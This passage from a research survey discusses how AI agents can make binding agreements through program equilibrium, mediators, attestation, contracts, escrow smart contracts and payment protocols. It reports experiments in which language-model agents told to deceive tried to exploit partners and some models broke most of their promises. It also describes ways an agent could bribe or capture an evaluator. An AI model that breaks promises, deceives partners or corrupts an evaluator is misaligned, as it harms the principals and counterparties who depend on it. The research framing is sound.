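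Kalai and colleagues also explain why commitments should depend on each other rather than on the resulting actions. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. In their model, each commitment must specify an action for every commitment the other player might choose, so every pair of commitments produces an outcome.

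These theorems show which outcomes programs can support, but they don't establish which one the agents will choose. In the data exchange, an equal split of 60 is a program equilibrium, but so is an agreement in which B always sends real data and A does so half the time, which gives A 42.5 and B 2.5. If A submits the text for this unequal agreement and B submits the text for the equal split, the texts don't match and both get nothing. Two programs that always send filler are also an equilibrium.

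The agents therefore have to agree on a program before they submit it. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, who have a deal only if both sign the same one. They expect non-binding talk to solve this problem in most cases, but the agents still have to bargain over who gets the larger share. In the preliminary draft *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) instead asks which commitments a designer should make available, and proves that a suitable protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome.

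### Groups and mediators

A program equilibrium protects an agreement only against a single player changing its program. In Tennenholtz's construction for several players, each program checks the others in order and punishes the first one that doesn't match. If A and B both change their programs, C's program punishes only A. Coalitions need stronger protection because two players may leave an agreement together.

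Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) proposed mediators for this purpose and developed the idea in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). A mediator is a reliable third party that offers to act for the players according to a published rule. Players are free to decline and act for themselves. In the data exchange, the mediator could send real data for both agents if both delegate, and filler for an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, each agent gets 30 by delegating and at most 0 by declining. The two can't both do better by declining together, because 60 is the most they can earn between them. Delegating to this mediator is therefore a strong equilibrium, which the exchange lacked without one.

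With three agents, the rule can make a threat credible. In the marketplace game, A and B could earn 90 by leaving, or 30 if C flooded their marketplace, but they might not expect C to pay the cost of flooding it. Suppose a mediator commits to dividing the joint earnings of 120 equally if all three delegate, and to flooding a marketplace chosen at random on behalf of any agent that the other two abandon. If A and B leave, they now expect 60 together instead of the 80 they would get by staying. The mediator thus guarantees the hostile response from outsiders that the alpha and beta forms of the characteristic function assume.

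How much a mediator can do depends on what it can observe. If it can see which marketplace A and B have chosen before it acts for C, it can limit them to 30. *Routing Mediators* (Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz) compares mediators with different information and identifies a class that can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against coalitions. But no mediator can help if C cannot reduce what A and B earn. If every pair can earn 90 whatever the third agent does, two agents will always do better by ignoring the mediator and working together.

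Someone also has to write the rule. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator alongside learning agents to maximize the agents' total welfare, subject to constraints that encouraged the agents to delegate to it. The CoopEval experiments in the next section offer mediators to language models.

All these designs are attractive for a coalition because they need no deposit, proof of a breach or future dealings. The programs respond to a cheat within the same exchange. A program such as FairBot, which accepts any partner that behaves well, can also support many coalitions without a separate contract for each. But these programs can punish only through the actions they control, and something must still hold the agents to the programs they have committed to.

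### What can one agent see of another?

Most AI agents today can't be read in the way these theorems require. An agent built on a language model consists of ordinary code, written instructions and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Companies often keep the weights secret, and even an agent that had another's weights couldn't tell from them what the other would do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, observe that an agent may only be able to query another model, or may know little more than which company made it.

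Partial information about the other program can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose A's program detects a cheating program with probability t, sends filler when it does, and never mistakes an honest program for a cheat. B then gets 30 by being honest and an average of 55 × (1 − t) by cheating, so B does at least as well by being honest if t is at least 25/55, or about 0.45. Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency more generally by giving each program a probability distribution over what the other might be. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation and led to more cooperation in simulated evolution. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program receives only a number that measures how much the other differs from it.

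Agents can also avoid the problem by committing to a program simpler than themselves. A language model can write a short program, show it to the other agents and let the program make the decision. The other agents then have to read only that program. This works for an exchange with clearly defined moves, but not for a job that requires the model's own judgment at every step.

### Is it the program that runs?

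B gains nothing by reading A's program if A then runs a different one. In Tennenholtz's model, the players share a computer that runs the programs they submitted. Agents on separate machines need another way to check, and remote attestation can provide one. It uses the protected environments described earlier in connection with the sale of inventions, and works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each processor.
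2. When A's operator loads a program into the protected environment, the processor computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.
3. B sends a random number, and the processor signs a statement that contains this number and the hash. The number stops A from reusing an old statement.
4. B checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the program A has published.

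If everything matches, B knows that a genuine processor loaded exactly that program. The hash can also cover a model's weights, so B can confirm that A is running a particular model without seeing the weights. This is useful only if B, or someone B trusts, has tested that model. Like Tennenholtz's program, the hash check accepts only an exact copy, so even a harmless update makes it fail until someone approves the new version.

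Attestation doesn't show what the program will do. If the program accepts new instructions from A's principal, the fingerprint can be genuine even when the principal has told the program to cheat. B must also trust the processor's manufacturer, and an attacker who extracts the signing key from a processor can forge attestations.

Attestation also doesn't stop the operator from shutting the program down a minute later and starting another. The agents can make replacement pointless by giving the approved program something its replacement would lack. For example, A and B could encrypt their datasets and let only the attested programs hold the keys. But A can still cheat if its operator can switch off the machine after B's key has arrived and before A's has left. Running both programs in one protected environment that releases the two keys together would prevent this, though it couldn't ensure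 that the encrypted files contained good data. Tennenholtz notes that the computer that runs the programs need not be the authority that carries out their decisions. If it isn't, the agents still need an enforcer to ensure those decisions are carried out.

Theorists disagree about what a commitment achieves if the other side can't observe it. According to Kalai and colleagues, Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro argued in 1985 that secretly instructing a delegate could not really change the equilibrium of a game. Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai argued in 1993 that it could, if one excludes equilibria that rest on empty threats. This dispute doesn't affect the exact-copy program, because it works only if it can read the other program's code.

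### Language models in games of visible code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can understand programs of this kind. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from an existing library and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To check that the models were following the logic, they also removed comments and class names, and in a harder version replaced almost every name with a random string.

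| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | Nearly all names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Newer models would probably do better, but even 88% accuracy would be enough for the data exchange if errors were equally likely for honest and cheating programs. A program that always sends real data would get 0.88 × 30 − 0.12 × 25 = 23.4 on average, and one that always sends filler would get 0.12 × 55 = 6.6. But a cheat can write code to mislead the reader. The programs in the library weren't written to do this, and the test didn't measure how they would treat an opponent that defects.

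In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The programs played ten rounds, and then each agent saw the results and the other's code and could rewrite its own. The agents repeated this ten times per run, with ten runs for each pairing. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximize their score, some to maximize it as cooperatively as possible, and others to use deception where it helped. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and one in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour.

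The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often but didn't do much better than their opponents. Both they and the agents that only maximized their score took moderate advantage of the cooperative ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated an evolving population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In the coin game, the agents that only maximized their score took over.

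This is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it may appear. The agents' programs read the opponent's code most in the first of the ten games and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and relied on variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves and need no access to code. Since each game had ten rounds, repetition could account for much of the cooperation. A one-round game would better test whether visible code can replace an enforcer. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a study by Hutter (2020) in which learning agents that could see each other's strategies did not settle on cooperation.

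The experiments also had only two players, who could see each other's code perfectly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner propose adding more agents to find out whether two of them would team up against a third.

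## What do AI agents do when they are given contracts?

An agent can sign a contract with another agent instead of reading that agent's code. Researchers have tested this on several kinds of AI agent, using their own software to enforce the contracts. The experiments therefore show how agents behave when someone else makes their agreements binding, but not whether agreements between AI agents are binding in practice.

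### Learning to sign

Early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, added a stage in which one agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. A journal version, with Mehul Damani, followed in 2024. The contract moves reward between the agents depending on what happens in the game, and can include a payment on signing. If everyone accepts, the agents can still choose any action, but the software adjusts their rewards automatically, so no agent can break the contract.

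In the data exchange, either agent gains 25 by sending filler instead of real data. A could propose a contract under which an agent that sends filler pays the other 30. Each agent then does better by sending real data, whatever the other does. If B sends filler, for example, A gets −25 + 30 = 5 by sending real data and 0 by also sending filler, since the two penalties cancel out.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them the largest possible total payoff. This is stronger than proving that an efficient equilibrium exists, and it requires strong assumptions. All the agents must observe the full state of the game. Contracts must be able to depend on everything the agents do, unless the state already reveals who departed from the plan. The model also assumes that utility is transferable,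 that payments can be as large as the most an agent could earn, and that one agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

As with other take-it-or-leave-it offers, the proposer keeps the whole gain. In the data exchange, A would make B pay its entire 30 on signing, leaving A with 60 and B with nothing. The theorem no longer holds if two or more agents can make proposals. An agent may then use its own contract to raise its payoff from rejecting a later one, and the outcome can be inefficient.

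Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In one, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so an agent would not agree to clean unless it received something in return. The agents therefore need a way to transfer reward to the cleaner as well as a way to enforce agreements. The contracts set how much reward an agent received for each piece of waste it removed, and the other agents shared in providing it.

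Agents with contracts earned more in total than agents trained separately without them in every game except a two-agent harvesting game, where the agents had enough space to stay out of each other's way. In the four- and eight-agent versions of Cleanup, standard training worked badly, probably because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to behave under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then let them learn which ones to propose and accept. In most of the harder games, the agents then did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all of them. This benchmark is weaker than it sounds, because the controller's task grows very quickly with the number of agents.

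The researchers wrote a contract template for each game, and these agents chose only one number in it, such as a price between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of waste. Language models can write the terms themselves. In 2023, Julian Yocum and co-authors extended the approach to language-model agents in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, using the video game Minecraft as a setting. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that those contracts still worked only by changing the agents' rewards.

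### Contracts against other ways of cooperating

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts with mediators, repeated play and reputation. They used four games in which self-interest undermines cooperation:

- a Prisoner's Dilemma;
- a public-goods game with three players;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns;
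- a traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Tewolde and colleagues prompted each model to maximize its own points and tried every combination of models three times.

In the contract games, each agent drafted a contract that moved points between the players depending on their actions. The agents voted for every draft they approved of, and the winning contract took effect if every player then accepted it. They chose mediators by the same kind of vote, and each agent then decided whether to delegate to the mediator.

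The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: partner's record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation: also the records of past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
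| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Game theory does not predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repetition and the fuller kind of reputation can all support full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, if the chance of another round in repeated games is high enough. In their experiments that chance was 80%, and 50% is enough in their Prisoner's Dilemma. But universal defection is also an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theory does not determine how often real agents will cooperate.

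The agents had the most trouble when they had to decide whom to trust. Giving them more information about reputations reduced cooperation, and they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. A well-designed contract makes the final decision easier because cooperating is then at least as good as defecting, whatever the others do. The drafted contracts achieved this 94% of the time in the public-goods game and 81% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the trust game, Claude succeeded 83% of the time and the other models between 50% and 67%.

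A group needs only one good draft contract if its members can recognize it. In most of the games, at least one draft won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The models could reach this agreement without being generous. In their written reasoning, they mostly cited their own payoffs and the strategies they expected from others, and without a mechanism, all but GPT-4o defected almost every time.

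The last column of the table comes from a simulation of users switching to models that earn more. It starts with equal shares of all six models and repeatedly increases the share of those that earn more than average. Without a mechanism, this favours defectors. GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games, loses its share, and the average payoff falls.

With contracts or mediators, selection instead removes the models that use them badly. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which explains most of the initial gap between mediators and contracts. Once such models become rare, almost all players cooperate. No model learns during the simulation, so the rise to 1.00 comes from a change in which models are playing, not from better contracts.

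Some agents can also make bad deals even when the average score is high. In the public-goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that each player gets when nobody contributes. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each gets when everyone contributes. Claude's average is very uncertain, with a reported margin of 0.62, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Because bad contracts are enforced too, an agent that is too generous when it signs may leave its principal worse off than if no contract had been available.

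### Promises, code and conversation

Wyse and colleagues' game, CT-Bench, is closer to a commercial deal, because the agents negotiate in ordinary language and then need several moves to carry out what they agreed. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 squares, most of them red or blue. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the neutral squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

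On 20 of the 80 boards both players can finish alone, on another 20 neither can, and on the remaining 40 only Red can. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models, mostly in games between two copies of the same model. They prompted the models to care only about their own scores.

In the main version of the game, the players cannot swap chips immediately. They can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they are free to break these promises. Without a contract, they broke 32% of their promises on average. Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

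Wyse and colleagues tested three types of contract that players could negotiate before the first move. A coded tile contract lists the squares for which each player will give its partner a chip, and a program transfers the chip when the partner moves there. If a player has no chip to give, it immediately scores zero. A natural-language contract covers the same kind of deal, but the only record is the negotiation, and another language model decides at each move whether the deal applies. In a points contract, each player promises the other up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal.

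The table gives the results for all six models. The joint score is the players' total as a fraction of the highest possible total, which is 140 points on every board.

| | No contract | Points contract | Natural-language tile contract | Coded tile contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score, with breakable promises | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Both players finish, with breakable promises | 60% | 62% | 57% | 79% |
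| Joint score, with immediate swaps | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

Coded tile contracts raised the joint score from 0.77 to 0.89 when players could break their promises, but only from 0.81 to 0.84 when they could swap chips immediately. This difference would make sense if the contracts helped mainly by protecting the player that performs first, since an immediate swap leaves no promise to break.

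The gain also came entirely from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models. The other three models' scores changed by 0.02 or less. On boards where neither player could finish alone, two copies of Haiku 4.5 already scored the maximum of 70 each without a contract, and signing coded contracts lowered this to 65. Agents that already keep their promises have little to gain from enforcement. However, the Llama model Scout broke 53% of its promises and still did no better with contracts, so the reliability of a model's promises can't fully explain which models gain from contracts.

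Games between different models show the effect of enforcement more clearly. On boards where each player needed the other, Qwen-3-30B moved first and GPT-4.1 second. Without a contract, Qwen kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen typically used GPT-4.1's resources to finish, then stopped cooperating. It averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With coded tile contracts, Qwen averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5. Enforcement protected GPT-4.1, the more reliable player, but Qwen also gained because GPT-4.1 could now rely on its promises.

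Players did worst with natural-language contracts on the same kind of board. Both players finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded one and 46% with a natural-language one. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 moves per game, but the players needed four, so they still had to make further deals. They proposed 3.0 more deals per game under coded contracts and 1.4 under natural-language ones. When they refused to trade, they gave the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under coded ones.

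Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the natural-language contract. Both kinds of contract were incomplete, but the models were more likely to treat the natural-language one as sufficient. Perhaps seeing a list of squares and having to confirm it made the gaps easier to notice. Bad enforcement seems a less likely explanation, since the judging model made only 3 mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved, though this count excludes any moves it wrongly refused to cover.

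### Paying in points or in kind

The points contracts come closest to transferable utility. The prompts told the models to maximize points, so a point was worth the same to either player. But the 20-point limit restricted which divisions the players could reach.

Suppose Red can finish alone in six moves, the fewest possible, and Blue could do the same if it had one red chip. Alone, Red scores 70 and Blue scores 0. If Red supplies the chip, Red scores 65 and Blue scores 75. Cooperation raises their combined score by 70 points, and the Shapley value divides this gain equally, giving Red 105 and Blue 35. Blue would have to give Red 40 points to reach that division. With transfers limited to 20 points, Red can get at most 85, and Blue keeps at least 55.

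Tile contracts can also compensate Red, but only if Red changes its plans. Each move that Blue covers saves Red a chip worth 5 points, so Red would have to find a route across blue squares and ask Blue to cover them. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to work out the route and the contract together.

On the boards where only Red could finish alone, tile contracts were more equal than points contracts. Just one player was to receive anything in 39% of the points contracts, and in 74% for the Qwen models. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red asked for 20 points in return for a single red chip and got 18. Of the tile contracts, 49% gave both players the same number of squares. Blue's average score was 68% higher with coded tile contracts than without a contract, while Red's did not change significantly. Blue, the weaker player, therefore received most of the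 gain, although Red could have refused to deal.

Bargaining power came partly from information and from moving first. When GPT-4.1 could see the other player's position and chips, Red negotiated a net payment of 12.9 points on these boards, but only 5.1 when both players' details were hidden. Red also made the first proposal in every negotiation. Even on boards where neither player had an advantage, it secured about 60% of the promised points in points contracts, whereas tile contracts stayed close to an equal split.

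But a favourable contract helped little if the players didn't act on it. When they could break their promises, two copies of GPT-4.1 signed a points contract in every game, yet both finished only 46% of the time, compared with 43% without one. On the boards where only Red could finish alone, the two copies never both did better than they could have done alone.

A points contract gives Red a reason to help, since a payment of 18 is worth more than a chip, but the players still have to arrange and provide the help. A coded tile contract transfers the chip itself. Transferable utility lets agents divide a gain in many ways, but they must first produce it, and these models did that better when the contract specified the work.

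More capable models might do better, and Wyse and colleagues call for testing them. In CoopEval, GPT-4o, released in 2024, did worst by a wide margin, which suggests that some failures come from the limits of older models rather than of contracts.

### No rival coalitions

None of these experiments tested which coalitions form when several are possible. CT-Bench has two players, so the only coalition with more than one member is the grand coalition. The reinforcement-learning games had up to eight agents, but one contract covered them all, any agent could veto it, and no smaller group could sign its own.

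CoopEval's public-goods game has three players, but a contract again needed everyone's consent. Two players would have gained nothing from a contract without the third anyway. Each player has 1 point to contribute, and the game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides the result equally among all three. If only two players contribute, each of them ends up with (2 × 1.5) / 3 = 1 point, the same as if nobody had contributed. So when all three players stay together in this game, they aren't passing up a more profitable contract between two of them.

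A better test would let pairs earn something without the third player and sign first. Three language models could play the game in which all three together earn 120, and any two can sign a contract that excludes the third. Researchers could compare a version where each pair earns 60, so that an equal division is in the core, with one where each pair earns 90 and the core is empty. If the models formed the same coalitions in both versions, the core would predict their behaviour poorly, even with perfect enforcement and freely transferable points.

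## What can code, platforms and courts enforce between AI agents today?

The agents in the contract experiments never had to find an enforcer. Outside the laboratory, agents can turn to a smart contract, a platform or a court. Suppose A orders a dataset of 10,000 records from B for 40 credits. As before, careful work costs B 25 credits and is worth 55 to A, while careless work costs B 5 and is worth 15 to A. If B works carefully, each agent gains 15. If B is careless, B gains 35 and A loses 25. A can also cheat by accepting careful work and not paying.

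The table shows how each enforcer would handle a complaint about careless data.

| | Smart contract with escrow | Platform | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices the breach? | The evaluator named in the contract | A, or the platform's own checks | A's principal |
| Who decides? | The evaluator | The platform's staff or software | A judge |
| What can B's side lose? | The fee and any deposit | Held payments, the account and future business | Any assets of B's principal that the court can reach |
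| Who can reverse the result? | Usually nobody, but sometimes an administrator or the ledger's operators | The platform, or a court | A higher court |

### From offer to payment in an escrow contract

A smart contract runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and update under shared rules. An agent uses the contract by signing a message that names one of the contract's functions and supplies the inputs. The computers all run the same code on the same inputs and record the new balances. If any step fails, they cancel the whole transaction.

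Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard escrow contract for jobs on Ethereum, a blockchain built for smart contracts. The proposal was still a draft in late 2026. The job between A and B would go as follows:

1. A creates a job that names B as the provider, sets a deadline and appoints an evaluator to judge the work.
2. A and B agree on the price, and A pays 40 into the contract.
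3. B delivers the data and submits the file's hash to the contract.
4. If the evaluator approves, the contract pays B. If the evaluator rejects the work, or the deadline passes without a decision, A can get its money back.

A cannot withdraw the 40 while B is working, so B no longer has to trust A to pay. But the draft lets A name itself as the evaluator. A could then take careful data, reject it and collect the refund, leaving B no better off than without the escrow. An independent evaluator prevents this only if it acts in time, because a missed deadline returns the money to A even if the work is good. The draft provides no way to appeal.

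In the official discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant asked why the client can't release the money itself, since that would be faster and more private when nobody disagrees. Another pointed out that the contract handles only one delivery, while some jobs have two phases, such as opening an investment and closing it later.

B has deposited nothing, so it risks only the fee. Suppose the evaluator always approves careful work and catches careless work with probability q. B gains 15 from careful work and an average of 40(1 − q) − 5 from careless work, so careful work is at least as profitable if q is 0.5 or more. If q is only 0.4, B would also have to put up a deposit of 10, forfeited on rejection, to make careful work as profitable as careless work.

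The fee is a much weaker deterrent when B handles A's money. In an example from Crapis and colleagues, a client hires an agent to exchange one digital currency for another. An add-on to the contract passes the client's capital to the agent at the start, and the agent must deposit the new currency before it can submit the job. If the agent disappears with the capital, the draft's recovery steps return the client's fee but not the capital. B could therefore give up a fee of 40 to keep capital of 1,000.

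*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes adding an underwriter, which charges a premium and decides how much collateral the agent must lock up before it receives the capital. In its running example, the premium is $0.20 and the collateral is $1. If the agent refuses to post collateral, the job goes ahead only if the client agrees to bear the whole risk. The arrangement gives the client more protection, but the agent needs money of its own to post as collateral.

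### Where the code stops

An escrow contract controls only the assets in it. It can't take money from B's bank account or stop B from selling a copy of A's data to C. It also depends on a source, which programmers call an oracle, to report what happens outside the ledger. Here the oracle is the evaluator. The hash can show which file B delivered, but not whether the records in it are accurate.

Sometimes code can judge the work. The evaluator may be another smart contract that checks a mathematical proof, such as a proof that B sorted a list correctly. But such a proof can't show that B recorded 10,000 prices accurately unless the contract has a reliable source to compare them with.

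In *SoK*, a survey of systems for trade between agents, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) distinguish two requirements for an evaluator. Soundness limits the chance of accepting bad work, while completeness gives an honest provider a practical way to have good work accepted. None of the 12 systems and standards fully met either requirement. Seven provided soundness under extra conditions, and five didn't provide it. Four provided completeness under extra conditions, four didn't provide it, and the requirement didn't apply to the other four. The test is strict because having to trust a hardware manufacturer counts as an extra condition.

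The evaluator may also be dishonest. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists several ways B could corrupt the evaluation: bribe the evaluator, secretly control it, create many evaluators to improve the odds of getting a friendly one, or substitute its own while the contract is assigning one. Careless work saves B 20, so B could pay up to 20 for a guaranteed approval, and an evaluator with less than that to lose has a reason to accept.

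Using several evaluators helps only if their mistakes are independent. If each of three evaluators catches careless work 80% of the time, a majority catches it 89.6% of the time. If all three run the same model and always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%.

The code itself may contain a mistake, and the computers running the ledger will still execute it exactly. The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, had collected about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. When an investor withdrew money, the contract sent the ether before it reduced the investor's recorded balance. In June 2016 an attacker used a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the contract updated the balance, and moved about 3.6 million ether out of the fund.

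A built-in waiting period kept the attacker from spending the ether. In July, most of the people who ran the ledger adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could recover their money. Those who objected kept the original ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic. The theft could be reversed only because enough people agreed to change the ledger, which they are unlikely to do for a dispute over 40 credits.

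The sample code published with ERC-8183 lets an administrator replace the contract's program, even while the contract holds A's money. It also lets the administrator raise the fees at any time, up to the full price, so B could finish the job and receive nothing. B would therefore have to trust the administrator as well as the evaluator.

The sample code also fails to refuse A's payment when the price differs from the one A expects, though the draft requires this. Without that check, if A has given the contract permission to take up to 100, B could raise the price from 40 to 100 just before A pays.

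A ledger's operators can exploit their control over the order of messages even when the code has no mistakes. A signed message takes effect only when an operator adds it to the next batch. The operator can read the waiting messages, work out what they will do and insert its own before or after them. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that agents using such systems to make commitments would face this kind of exploitation. If agents announce their commitments one at a time, the operator can see theirs before choosing its own.

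Sun and colleagues add that agents may feed a contract false information, or may need privacy that makes the contract slower and more limited. Checking that an agent has kept a commitment requires either cryptographic proof or monitoring backed by penalties. Most systems in 2023 relied on monitoring because proofs required so much computation. Proving the output of a neural network the size of GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, took 10 to 20 times as much computing time as running it. But penalties fail when a rare opportunity to cheat is worth far more than the deposit the agent would lose, and one such exploit caused a loss of $20 million. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend testing AI agents on blockchains, where other participants can make real money by exploiting them.

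*Smart treaties* (2025) examines whether this technology could help states make binding agreements. The same limits would apply. A government could deposit money that it forfeits if its country pollutes too much, but the contract would need an honest report of the pollution. The deposit would also have to exceed the country's gain from breaking the treaty, which could be billions of dollars.

### Payment protocols

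Several new systems let agents pay for things, but they mostly establish that a payment is authorized, not that the seller has done the work. One is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, A's principal can sign a mandate that sets limits in advance, such as up to 50 credits for a dataset of at least 10,000 records. When A finds B's offer, B signs the order and A signs a mandate for that purchase. B and the payment companies then check the signatures and limits. They must use ordinary code, because a language model might make a mistake or be tricked.

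If A's principal later denies having authorized the purchase, B can produce the signed mandate. A card network can compare it with the complaint, according to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But the mandate can't show whether the records were accurate. The specification also doesn't cover how to resolve disputes or how one shopping agent could delegate its authority to another. Google's sample programs only simulate payment companies. Work on the specification is to continue at FIDO, an industry body for authentication standards.

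Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a standard, created with OpenAI and Meta, for agents that buy from businesses. (ERC-8183's escrow contract has the same name but is a different system.) OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* limits what a careless or manipulated agent can spend by giving it a single-use payment token with a maximum amount and an expiry date. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* makes the merchant responsible for refunds and chargebacks (card payments reversed after a complaint). The protocol therefore leaves disputes about performance to the existing card system.

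The standard's first major use was ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. According to Eco, a payments company, OpenAI retired it in March 2026 after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it, but work on the standard continued.

x402 is simpler. When A requests B's data, B's server replies with a price. A signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold the value of a dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the payment to the ledger, and B's server releases the data. Coinbase contributed the protocol to a foundation that began operating in July 2026 with 40 members, including Google, Visa and Mastercard (Linux Foundation (2026) announced the launch). The x402 documentation describes an optional escrow, but its purpose is to let sellers collect many small charges together, not to hold money until a buyer accepts the work.

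Small payments can partly replace an evaluator. A could buy the records in 100 batches for 0.4 credits each and stop if a batch is bad. A would lose at most 0.4 credits to a seller that sends obvious filler. This does not help if A discovers only months later that all the records are wrong.

### How much do agents use these systems?

The reported payment counts are large but are a poor measure of trade. The x402 project claimed more than 100 million payments within a few months when it announced its second version. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, counted more than 138 million on one blockchain, Base.

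Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found a similar number, 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, and traced where the money went. The payments totaled $44.1 million, averaging about 32 cents each. In 21% of them, the money went back to the same wallet or circulated within a closed group. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, which might belong to one operator or to a company that manages wallets for its customers. Only 15% reached someone outside any group the researchers could identify.

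Payments are easy to manufacture because facilitators usually cover the ledger's fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing the total would cost about $356,000 in such fees. The biggest sustained fall in payments came when the largest facilitator began charging for its service in January 2026. Trade between independent parties was worth at most $20.3 million, and only $188,000 demonstrably reached a service listed in the main catalog. Even for that $188,000, the ledger doesn't show whether sellers delivered what buyers paid for.

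ERC-8004, another Ethereum proposal, is meant to help A decide whether to trust B before paying. It has three registries: one for agents' identities, one for feedback from clients and one for independent checks of agents' work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied its use on three blockchains until May 2026 and found more than 170,000 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and a working service. The registry for independent checks, which matters most for judging quality, was not yet in operation.

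The feedback was also unreliable. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of being fake identities working together. On Base, removing their reviews left 87% of rated agents with no valid feedback. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Losing a reputation that costs five cents to replace won't deter B from saving 20 credits.

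Even genuine feedback might describe a previous owner's work, because an ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) adds that an identity need not be tied to a verified person or company. It also notes that a good reputation brings larger jobs, which increase the owner's temptation to cheat.

### What a platform can do

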